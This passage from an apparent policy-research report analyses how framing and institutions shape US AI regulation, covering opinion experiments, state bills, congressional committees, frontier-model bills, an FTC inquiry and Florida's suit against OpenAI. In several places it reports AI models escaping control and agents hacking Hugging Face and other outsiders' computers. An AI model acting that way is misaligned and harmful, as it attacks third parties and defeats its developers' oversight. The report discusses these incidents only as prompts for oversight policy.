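Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to asking who should act. They ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three on AI at work, three on policing and three on warfare. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from government authorities or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally.

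People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred government to firms and international rules to national ones, but these differences were about a quarter as large. On average, they favoured government rules for policing and warfare but had no clear preference between government and firms for the workplace. Their preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for policing or the workplace.

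Work and war are different uses of AI with different consequences, and Lundgren and Tallberg introduced each with its own benefits and risks. These differences, rather than the framing alone, may explain why respondents were more willing to accept company rules for workplace AI and wanted government rules for military AI. Companies run most workplaces, so it is reasonable to give them more say there. To isolate the effect of the description, the researchers would have had to present the same system, such as software that tracks people's movements, as a workplace tool to some respondents and as a military tool to others.

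Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the order of the three subjects. The preference for government was 4 percentage points stronger for the second subject than for the first, and 3 points stronger for the third than for the first. Since the preference averaged only about 3 points, it must have been weak for the first subject. Respondents may have grown tired, or thinking about one use of AI may have influenced their views of the next. Opinions about who should write the rules therefore seem fairly easy to change, though the preference for safety did not show this pattern.

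The choice between "government authorities" and "technology firms" is also much coarser than the choices in real AI policy. It puts the Federal Trade Commission in the same category as the Pentagon, but the steering claim is about which of those two would act. The public's views may not predict those of officials either. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety and more on government authority than other respondents did.

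### Tests for campaigners

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, had the least. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which do advocacy and campaign work. Campaigners usually want to know which harm will get people to act, which helps explain why the study measured mobilisation but is no reason to dismiss the result.

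Research by Social Change Lab found a different order of concerns, with AI-enabled warfare causing the most concern, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*. The two results need not conflict, because concern and willingness to act are different outcomes. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and funders could use immediately.

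A few researchers record what people do as well as what they say they would do. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and measured signatures on real Change.org petitions as well as demand for government policy. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and substantial demand for government action. Signing a petition takes more effort than answering a survey question, but still very little.

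Communications researchers have also tested frames that can cover almost any AI harm. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, recommends describing AI as an issue of power, including who controls it and who bears the risks. The toolkit lists more support for "regulation and oversight" among the benefits of this frame. The institute's research, described in its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), involved 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024. That total includes short interviews and group discussions as well as survey experiments, so fewer people took part in the randomised comparisons. "Regulation and oversight" is also so broad that the sponsor of almost any AI bill could claim the extra support.

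This is a problem for anyone who wants frontier oversight. A campaign that follows Trippenbach and colleagues' findings and talks mainly about children may well attract more supporters than a campaign about extinction. But if the steering claim is right, those supporters will tend to ask for measures that protect children, such as age verification, and may have no particular interest in testing frontier models. To test this, researchers would have to count the people each message mobilises and also ask them to rank specific bills.

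### Whether one worry displaces another

Critics of the AI safety movement have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from current harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

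Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how large the impact would be. As intended, the existential headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

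| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First (3,000 people, US) | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third (4,800 people, US) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second (3,000 people, US and UK) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
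| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The effect did not replicate in the larger third experiment, where the estimate and its unadjusted p-value suggest that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

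This is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about public concern. But the crowding-out claim is that narrower harms such as deepfakes displace frontier oversight, which is the opposite direction. The experiments included a group that read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. That comparison would be more relevant, and the data are public, but the regressions in the article focus on the existential headlines. Even a clear result would only show how worried people are. Someone can worry just as much about rogue AI after reading about deepfakes and still think that one AI law is enough for this year.

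Brodeur and colleagues' results hint that a narrow worry can spread to AI as a whole. People who read that AI uses a lot of energy became about 10 points more pessimistic, on the 200-point scale, about AI's overall effect on humanity. People who read about AI saving energy in buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. The researchers suspect that people group very different technologies as "AI". If so, a campaign against one AI harm might make people warier of other AI, which would help frontier oversight. It could also make support for oversight shallow, because people who don't distinguish between AI systems may not care which ones a law covers.

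### Nudges, household savings and the carbon tax

Climate researchers have tested more directly whether one measure reduces support for another. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) studied a *nudge*, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or changing prices much. Their nudge enrolled households in a green-energy plan by default. In six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, introducing it reduced support for a carbon tax.

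Hagmann and colleagues argued that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. Their results fit this explanation. The crowding out disappeared once participants learned how little the nudge would achieve and came to see the tax as less costly, and support for the nudge did not fall. This suggests that supporters of a small measure can protect a larger one by being honest about how little the small one would achieve. A senator trying to pass a watermarking bill, however, has little reason to stress how easily people can remove watermarks.

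In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, Werfel (2017) found a similar effect with actions that people had already taken. The survey experiments involved more than 14,000 people in Japan. Some participants, chosen at random, first had to list what they had done to save energy since the Fukushima nuclear accident. They were then less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more. The data suggested that listing these actions made personal effort seem more important relative to government regulation.

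Other climate experiments suggest the opposite. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) found that focusing on personal sustainable behavior rarely hinders support for climate policy and can boost it. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) ran an experiment with more than 650 participants on aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Participants who learned about the proposal did more to limit emissions than those who did not, apparently because it alarmed them. Many people had feared that hearing about it would make the public less willing to cut emissions. So an apparent fix can reduce support for stronger action when it seems to solve the problem cheaply, but increase effort when it makes the problem seem more frightening.

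These studies all concern several responses to one problem. A default energy plan and a carbon tax both cut emissions, so a person who believes in the first has some reason to think the second less necessary. People seem to have less reason to think that checking the ages of chatbot users reduces the risk of a frontier model escaping human control. The mechanism that Hagmann and colleagues propose would be more plausible for two measures against deepfakes, such as a watermarking mandate and a ban on certain uses. Within frontier oversight, the closest match is probably a voluntary safety agreement or a transparency law like California's SB 53. Either could persuade people that the government has dealt with severe AI risks, and so weaken support for mandatory testing. If the climate results carry over to AI, these weaker forms of frontier oversight may be the measures most likely to reduce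 support for stronger ones.

AI measures may also compete for legislators' time more than for public support. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, even the less popular kinds of proposal received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so people seem willing to support many kinds of AI regulation at once. But a legislative committee with time for only one more AI bill before the session ends might take up age verification and let a frontier bill die, even though most voters want both. Opinion surveys would show no fall in support for the frontier bill. Conversely, a frontier bill might lose five points in the polls after an age-verification law passes but lose no votes in the legislature, because few voters would choose their representative on that issue.

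## Surveys of legislators and the record of bills and committees

Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators for their views and followed AI bills through hearings and votes, which brought their study closer to real lawmaking than the opinion experiments were. The study covers 2019 to 2022, when neither party had a settled position on AI.

### A survey of 129 legislative offices

In December 2021, the three researchers followed up their email experiment on stories and expert information by inviting 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. With so few replies, offices already interested in AI may well be overrepresented. Republicans were 65% of respondents but only 54% of all state legislators. Nobody took part from Texas or from California, which later passed SB 53.

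The parties mostly agreed on general questions. Of all respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans).

The parties disagreed on who should regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Support for building the government's capacity and expertise in AI was also about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. But the parties did not differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45% of respondents supported. Frontier oversight can involve both kinds of measure, and if these answers still hold, a law requiring developers to assess their own models would start with broader support than one creating a government office to test them.

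Legislators also judged whether the risks of particular uses of AI outweighed the benefits. For police use, 51% of Democrats thought they did, against 18% of Republicans, and the gap was about as wide for autonomous weapons (65% against 29%). The parties gave almost the same answer on personalised recommendations, such as those on social media (53% and 48%). The gap on labour automation (30% against 18%) is too small to rely on, because the sample contained only about 43 Democrats, which gives each of their percentages a margin of error of roughly 15 points.

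Like many of the experiments on the public, these questions compare different uses of AI, so the differences in the answers do not show that relabelling one product would change anyone's vote. The histories of particular bills are more useful for testing this, because sponsors sometimes changed how they described a bill partway through the legislative process.

### Subsystem shopping in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

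Political scientists use the term *policy subsystem* for the people, institutions and ideas that surround one policy area, such as insurance or criminal justice. Each subsystem has its familiar opponents, its usual account of the problem and its favoured tools. Jacobson and colleagues introduced the term *subsystem shopping* for the strategic choice of a policy area in which to place a new issue. In venue shopping, a sponsor looks for a friendlier institution, often for a single bill, whereas subsystem shopping is a search for a friendlier policy area and can happen within the same institution. For example, a judiciary committee can hear a bill as a question of criminal justice, which has divided the parties for decades, or as a question of how the government uses software, where the parties have no such long-standing division.

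The researchers chose their cases from 19 possible AI laws in a National Conference of State Legislatures database. They excluded measures that regulated nothing, such as those that only created task forces, which left five. They studied four of these, omitting an Alabama law on facial recognition because they could not get enough of the legislative record.

The 2019 Idaho bill covered pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first presented the bill as protection against racial bias, and it required evidence that the tools were free of bias. Opponents in the House judiciary committee denied that such bias existed or called it speculative. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then argued that the main problem was secrecy, because outsiders could not see how the software weighed its factors. A witness from the ACLU,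 a civil liberties group, helped move the discussion away from crime by describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The bill narrowly cleared the committee. Legislators then removed the bias requirement but still required the tools' documents to be open to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously.

Here the description and the policy tool changed together while the committee stayed the same. Chaney needed votes and gave up the contested argument along with the contested requirement, so the new description does not by itself explain the new tool. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, had a central part in drafting the bill. Its members lose business when courts release more defendants without bail, so they had reason to want the software regulated under either description.

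In Illinois the argument moved the other way, from privacy towards race. A 2019 bill required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. The House labour committee approved it without debate or witnesses, and it passed with support from both parties. Two years later, legislators proposed an amendment requiring employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if the employers relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A Republican on the cybersecurity and data analytics committee defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. The older argument about race and the burden on business still came up, even though a technology committee was discussing the amendment.

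In 2021 Colorado legislators considered a bill requiring insurers to test their own AI systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against it or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it. The vote followed party lines. A 2022 bill on facial recognition was stricter, since it paused new purchases by police and public schools, but some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that including schools took the issue out of the usual argument over policing.

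That may be right, but the two bills also differed in other ways. The insurance bill regulated private companies with experienced lobbyists, while the facial recognition bill restricted public bodies. No academics testified on the insurance bill, while six supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Any of these differences could explain the Republican votes, and four cases are too few to tell which one does.

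The researchers acknowledge that they studied only laws that passed. Their sample therefore could not include a bill that failed because its sponsor talked about racial bias, which would be strong evidence that the way a risk is described can keep a policy tool from being adopted. None of the four cases concerned frontier models.

### Counting bills by subject

Jacobson and colleagues cite a count of nearly 150 AI bills introduced in the states between 2019 and 2022, far fewer than in 2025 alone. The share that passed seems to have stayed about the same. About one in eight of the earlier bills passed (19 in total), and Curl and Rozenshtein's totals for 2025 give the same proportion. If legislatures could pass only a fixed number of AI laws a year, that share should have fallen sharply as the number of bills grew. The stable share is therefore evidence against the simplest version of crowding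 out, in which every AI bill takes a place that another one needed. The evidence is weak because different organisations compiled the lists, and the totals do not show whether ambitious bills lost out to easy ones.

Frontier laws make up very little of the total. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes three state laws on frontier developers. Most states have had less reason to try to pass one because they have no large AI developer of their own, so the small number is not necessarily the result of crowding out.

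A more detailed comparison by subject depends on who sorts the legislation. Curl and Rozenshtein sort by harm, and their groups overlap. Jacobson and colleagues sorted by policy area and by whether a law regulated anything. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), from another law firm, lists each federal bill with its sponsor, a summary and its status. It includes the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would prohibit distributing deceptive AI-generated images or audio of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. It also includes the Health Tech Investment Act, which concerns what Medicare pays for health services that use algorithms. Counting both as AI bills would combine a restriction on AI with a measure that helps sellers of AI get paid.

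Bills that combine several subjects are also hard to classify. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, covers frontier models, cybersecurity, education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centres, among other subjects. It could count as one frontier bill or as an entry under each heading. Even the frontier category has no agreed boundary. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state frontier bills with the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary frameworks. It found that they differ on key definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation.

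A dataset could test the steering claim only if it recorded how sponsors described a problem separately from the remedy they proposed. Suppose a compiler files every bill that bans fake images of candidates under "elections", and every bill that requires watermarks under "technology". Frame and policy tool would then match almost perfectly, but only because the compiler had used the tool to decide the frame.

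### Which committees took up AI

Committee records avoid that problem, since the chambers decide where bills go, but a single committee can cover many subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), a guide from a group that campaigns on AI risk, sets out which committees can act on AI. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees interstate commerce, science and technology policy, the FTC, and the standards institute NIST. A bill that treats AI as a deceptive product and one that treats it as a matter for technical standards could therefore both go to Commerce. The difference in framing might affect only the choice of subcommittee or agency, which a count of referrals by committee would miss.

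Hearings are more varied. In September 2025, a Senate Commerce subcommittee on science, manufacturing and competitiveness discussed the administration's plan for AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2025). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI in June 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, warned about advanced chips reaching China and about economic risks (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). The Banking Committee handles export controls in the Senate, so chips brought AI within its remit.

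Each of these hearings fit its committee's usual business. The steering claim predicts this, but given King's account of ambitious chairs, so does the rival explanation.

One investigation fits the rival explanation better. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about plans for a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management to examine the company's role in a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). A disaster management subcommittee seems an odd place to investigate hacking, but Hawley chairs it. A committee's powers may matter too, since an investigator might prefer one that can issue subpoenas unilaterally, whatever the problem is. The Future of Life Institute notes that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee,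 has sought this power, which the Homeland Security Committee already has.

The same doubt applies to referrals in the House. In July 2026 the House sent the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier models, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's official purpose is to oversee frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", a phrase that also appears in the House rule on Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction. The wording may have secured the referral to that committee, but drafters also use such words because the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and the lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, sits on both committees.

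The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, still had a blank space for the official purpose. The sponsors' letters or notes from the next few weeks might show whether they had a committee in mind when they filled it in.

### Where federal frontier bills would put oversight

Federal proposals on frontier models describe broadly similar dangers but give the work to different departments.

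| Proposal | Where oversight would sit | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | A new evaluation programme in the Energy Department | Mandatory testing before a model reaches the market |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, draft of June 2026) | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Evaluation of American and competitors' AI systems |
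| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan and others, July 2026) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Rules, incident reports and licences for outside verifiers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran, July 2026) | The Homeland Security Department, consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence | Emergency orders to developers |

Hawley's bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would apply to developers whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and took over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, so it has experience testing dangerous technology in secret. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two senators were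 pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill.

The House drafts favoured the Commerce Department, which already had CAISI, the government's centre for evaluating AI. DLA Piper notes that the June draft took its text on CAISI from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Kingdon described this kind of reuse.

By July the design had changed. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives nearly all the work to the new under secretary. The under secretary would have 180 days to make several sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill never mentions CAISI. The post describes CAISI as short of resources and talent but expresses doubt that a new office in the same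 department would do better.

The House Science Committee (2026) drafted a third arrangement in June. It would have the Commerce Secretary set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" through the under secretary for standards. The government had already renamed the existing centre from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The committee's draft would have changed the emphasis again, to security, but kept the work in the Commerce Department. The committee oversees NIST, which houses the existing centre, and that may explain its choice of department better than whether the work is framed as safety, standards or security.

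The Kill Switch Act looks more like a response to a particular frame. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident in which two of its models escaped. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems (Office of Representative Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The loss of control led naturally to a shutdown power, and the word "cyber" may have suggested Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act reached the House the same week, but its sponsors had already written a frontier draft in June, so the incident cannot have been their original reason for choosing Commerce.

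One institution can also copy another's policy tools. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's SB 53, but according to Trahan's summary, theft of model weights and loss of control count even if nobody dies or is injured. California sends incident reports to its emergency services office, while the federal bill would send them to the Commerce Department. The sponsors could evidently change the agency while keeping the same account of the danger and much of the same remedy.

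Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October 2026 that included a federal role in AI testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). After the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, some of her colleagues began to argue over whether the existing committees could handle AI.

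### The dispute over a Senate select committee

A select committee is a panel that a chamber creates for a particular subject, outside its standing committees. Senator Ruben Gallego had already asked the leaders of both parties to create a bipartisan one on AI at the start of the next Congress. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* (Office of Senator Gallego) linked the request to a former Anthropic researcher's warning that companies were rushing to build AI that could improve itself and destroy humanity. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar call in September, saying that Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy.

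The idea of a select committee became part of a leadership contest in November, when Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for majority leader. On 19 November John Hickenlooper wrote to both men, urging them to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). His reasons included entry-level jobs, energy bills, water, inequality, war and terrorism. He argued that the committee would complement the existing ones and help to position Democrats as the party Americans trust. Gallego and Luján had stressed bipartisanship, but Hickenlooper's appeal to party advantage could lead to the outcome that Jacobson and colleagues feared, in which one party comes to own the issue.

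Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee instead, along with stronger oversight by existing committees. He argued that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). His plan also included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995. Schumer's spokesperson replied that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming Democratic committee chairs on an AI agenda. In *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), the Associated Press described the wider argument as one about how best to establish guardrails quickly.

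All three senators described AI in much the same way, as a danger to security, work and household budgets at once. Yet Hickenlooper favored a select committee, Van Hollen a joint committee, and Schumer working through the existing committee chairs. Their positions in the leadership contest may explain more of this difference than their descriptions of AI do. An incumbent leader has good reason to work through committee chairs, whose support is valuable, while a challenger gains by offering something new. On 23 November, Giella cited a tally of 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen and about 31 undecided or unclear.

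The effect of a new committee would depend heavily on whether it could approve bills. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy owed much of its influence to its exclusive jurisdiction. If a new panel only held hearings, Commerce, Banking and the other committees would still handle the bills they handle now, though the panel could change how their members describe AI. Van Hollen wants the joint committee to help develop legislation. Hickenlooper's letter does not specify whether the select committee would.

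## Case evidence: consumer protection and product safety

While senators argued over which committee should write AI law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating AI developers under a consumer-protection power dating from 1938. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to restrict the development of new models under a state law against unfair business practices. The European Union has a general AI statute, but built it on its rules for machinery, toys and other goods. All these laws treat AI mainly as something a company sells, so they fit frontier models least well before release, when nothing is on sale yet.

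### What the FTC can order

Section 5 of the FTC Act has separate tests for deception and unfairness. A deceptive claim must be likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably, and it must matter to customers' decisions. In an unfairness case, the FTC must show that the injury is substantial, hard to avoid, and not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires the FTC to prove that the company meant any harm.

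The FTC can force companies to hand over information in two main ways. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order them to file special reports even when it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law, as it did for its 2025 study of companion chatbots. When it does suspect a violation, it can issue a *civil investigative demand*, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or sworn testimony. A company that refuses faces no automatic penalty, so the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

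If the FTC finds a violation, it can bring a case before its own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. Most companies settle by signing a *consent order*, which binds them to certain terms, often for 20 years. They usually don't have to admit wrongdoing.

A first violation of section 5 usually brings no fine. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its injunction power to recover customers' money. Once a company is under an order, each breach can bring a fine of about $53,000, so the total can become large. Facebook, for example, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order. In a first FTC case against an AI developer, the terms of the order would therefore matter more than any fine.

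### A dangerous model that misled nobody

Suppose a developer announces that its new model sometimes attacks other people's computers, and releases it anyway. A deception case would probably fail, because the company told the truth. An unfairness case looks more promising. Customers can read the warning and decide not to use the model, but the people whose computers it attacks cannot reasonably avoid the injury. The FTC would not have to wait for an attack, since the statute covers practices "likely to cause" injury, and the FTC can seek an injunction against a company that is about to break the law.

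The other parts of the test are harder to meet. The FTC's unfairness policy excludes speculative harm, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe is hard to present as a likely injury, even if accepting that chance would be reckless. The court would also have to weigh the danger against the model's benefits, and the benefits of a general-purpose model include almost everything its customers do with it. Finally, the injury has to fall on consumers, a category that can include small businesses but does not easily cover a government network.

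The FTC has taken an AI system out of use on grounds of unfairness. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years. But the FTC acted after customers had been harmed, and the agreement restricted a company that used AI rather than one that developed it.

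It is also unclear how the FTC would word an order about a frontier model. It ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a "reasonable" data-security programme, but a federal appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because it was too vague to enforce. An order to make a model reasonably safe would have the same defect. The FTC would need to specify tests or controls, and would probably have to borrow them from developers' safety frameworks or from CAISI, the government's testing centre. The LabMD case also took almost five years from complaint to ruling, which is longer than most AI models stay on the market.

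A consent order could avoid some of these problems. The FTC's privacy settlements often require an outside assessor to examine the company every two years, and an AI developer could agree to similar assessments of its models. That would be a form of frontier oversight, though it would cover only one company and depend on its willingness to settle.

The FTC's response to an AI risk would also depend on its leadership. In 2024 the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025 it set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not met the statute's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. By then the chair was Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original decision. The statute, the product and the alleged harm were the same, so a different description of the risk cannot explain the reversal.

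### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began its inquiry in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and the inquiry became public on 30 September. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called it the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. A senior FTC official said the agency planned to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

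On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies, whom they did not name, had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). At that point the FTC was still gathering evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law.

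The list of documents reflects the legal tests. The FTC needs a company's advertisements to show what the company promised its customers, even though they reveal very little about why an agent attacked a website. The consumer-protection frame has therefore influenced the investigation, although the incidents that prompted it mostly involved outsiders' computers.

It is much less clear that this frame brought the FTC in. The official told Reuters that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and that the hack made the matter more urgent. Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which had cited no statute for its own demands, whereas the FTC can go to court to enforce its subpoenas. An official who holds both posts and wants documents has a good reason to describe the problem as consumer harm. If that was Ferguson's reason,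 he chose the frame because he needed the legal power.

In late September, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for any harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests and the tests result in hacks. This is a mechanical cause in Stone's terms, and it resembles negligence law more than a consumer protection case about misleading customers.

The inquiry might still affect how companies build models. While preparing to go public, Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to model design. Companies list many unlikely risks in these disclosures, so this is weak evidence of what the FTC will do, but it suggests that Anthropic's lawyers would not rule out an order to change its models.

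### Florida's request to restrict development

Florida's case against OpenAI began on 1 June 2026 as a fairly conventional consumer suit. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave false and dangerous answers, encouraged self-harm and collected data from children. It also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

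Florida's law is in some ways stronger than the federal one. Its courts have called a practice unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, unethical or substantially injurious to consumers, which gives judges more discretion than the FTC's test does. The state can also seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation without first obtaining an order. Wilful violations include those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, so the total could be very large, depending on how a court counts violations.

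In its defective-design claim, the state argues that OpenAI and Altman knew of potential harms that included, "according to them", human extinction, and that such dangers outweigh the benefits of ChatGPT. A product-liability claim about a chatbot therefore includes the most extreme frontier risk. But the state requested ordinary remedies in June: penalties, damages, limits on collecting data from children under 13, and an end to misleading claims and missing warnings. It did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing anything.

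The state also worded its complaint to stay in its own courts. One claim relies on the federal children's online privacy law, but only as a standard for what counts as unfair in Florida, and the complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim. OpenAI moved the case to federal court anyway, arguing that it raised a federal question. In July the state asked the judge to send it back (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). She did, finding that the federal court lacked jurisdiction and that complete preemption, which makes a state claim federal when federal law fully displaces it, did not apply (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The description of the case did help determine the venue here, but only because lawyers wrote it with that venue already in mind.

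On 28 September, with the case back in Highlands County, the state asked for a much broader temporary injunction. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* notes that the restriction on development would also apply to Altman. OpenAI could continue development if it accepted outside safeguards, although headlines described the request as a halt. The request is therefore closer to a licence condition than to a ban, and closer to frontier oversight than anything the FTC has publicly sought.

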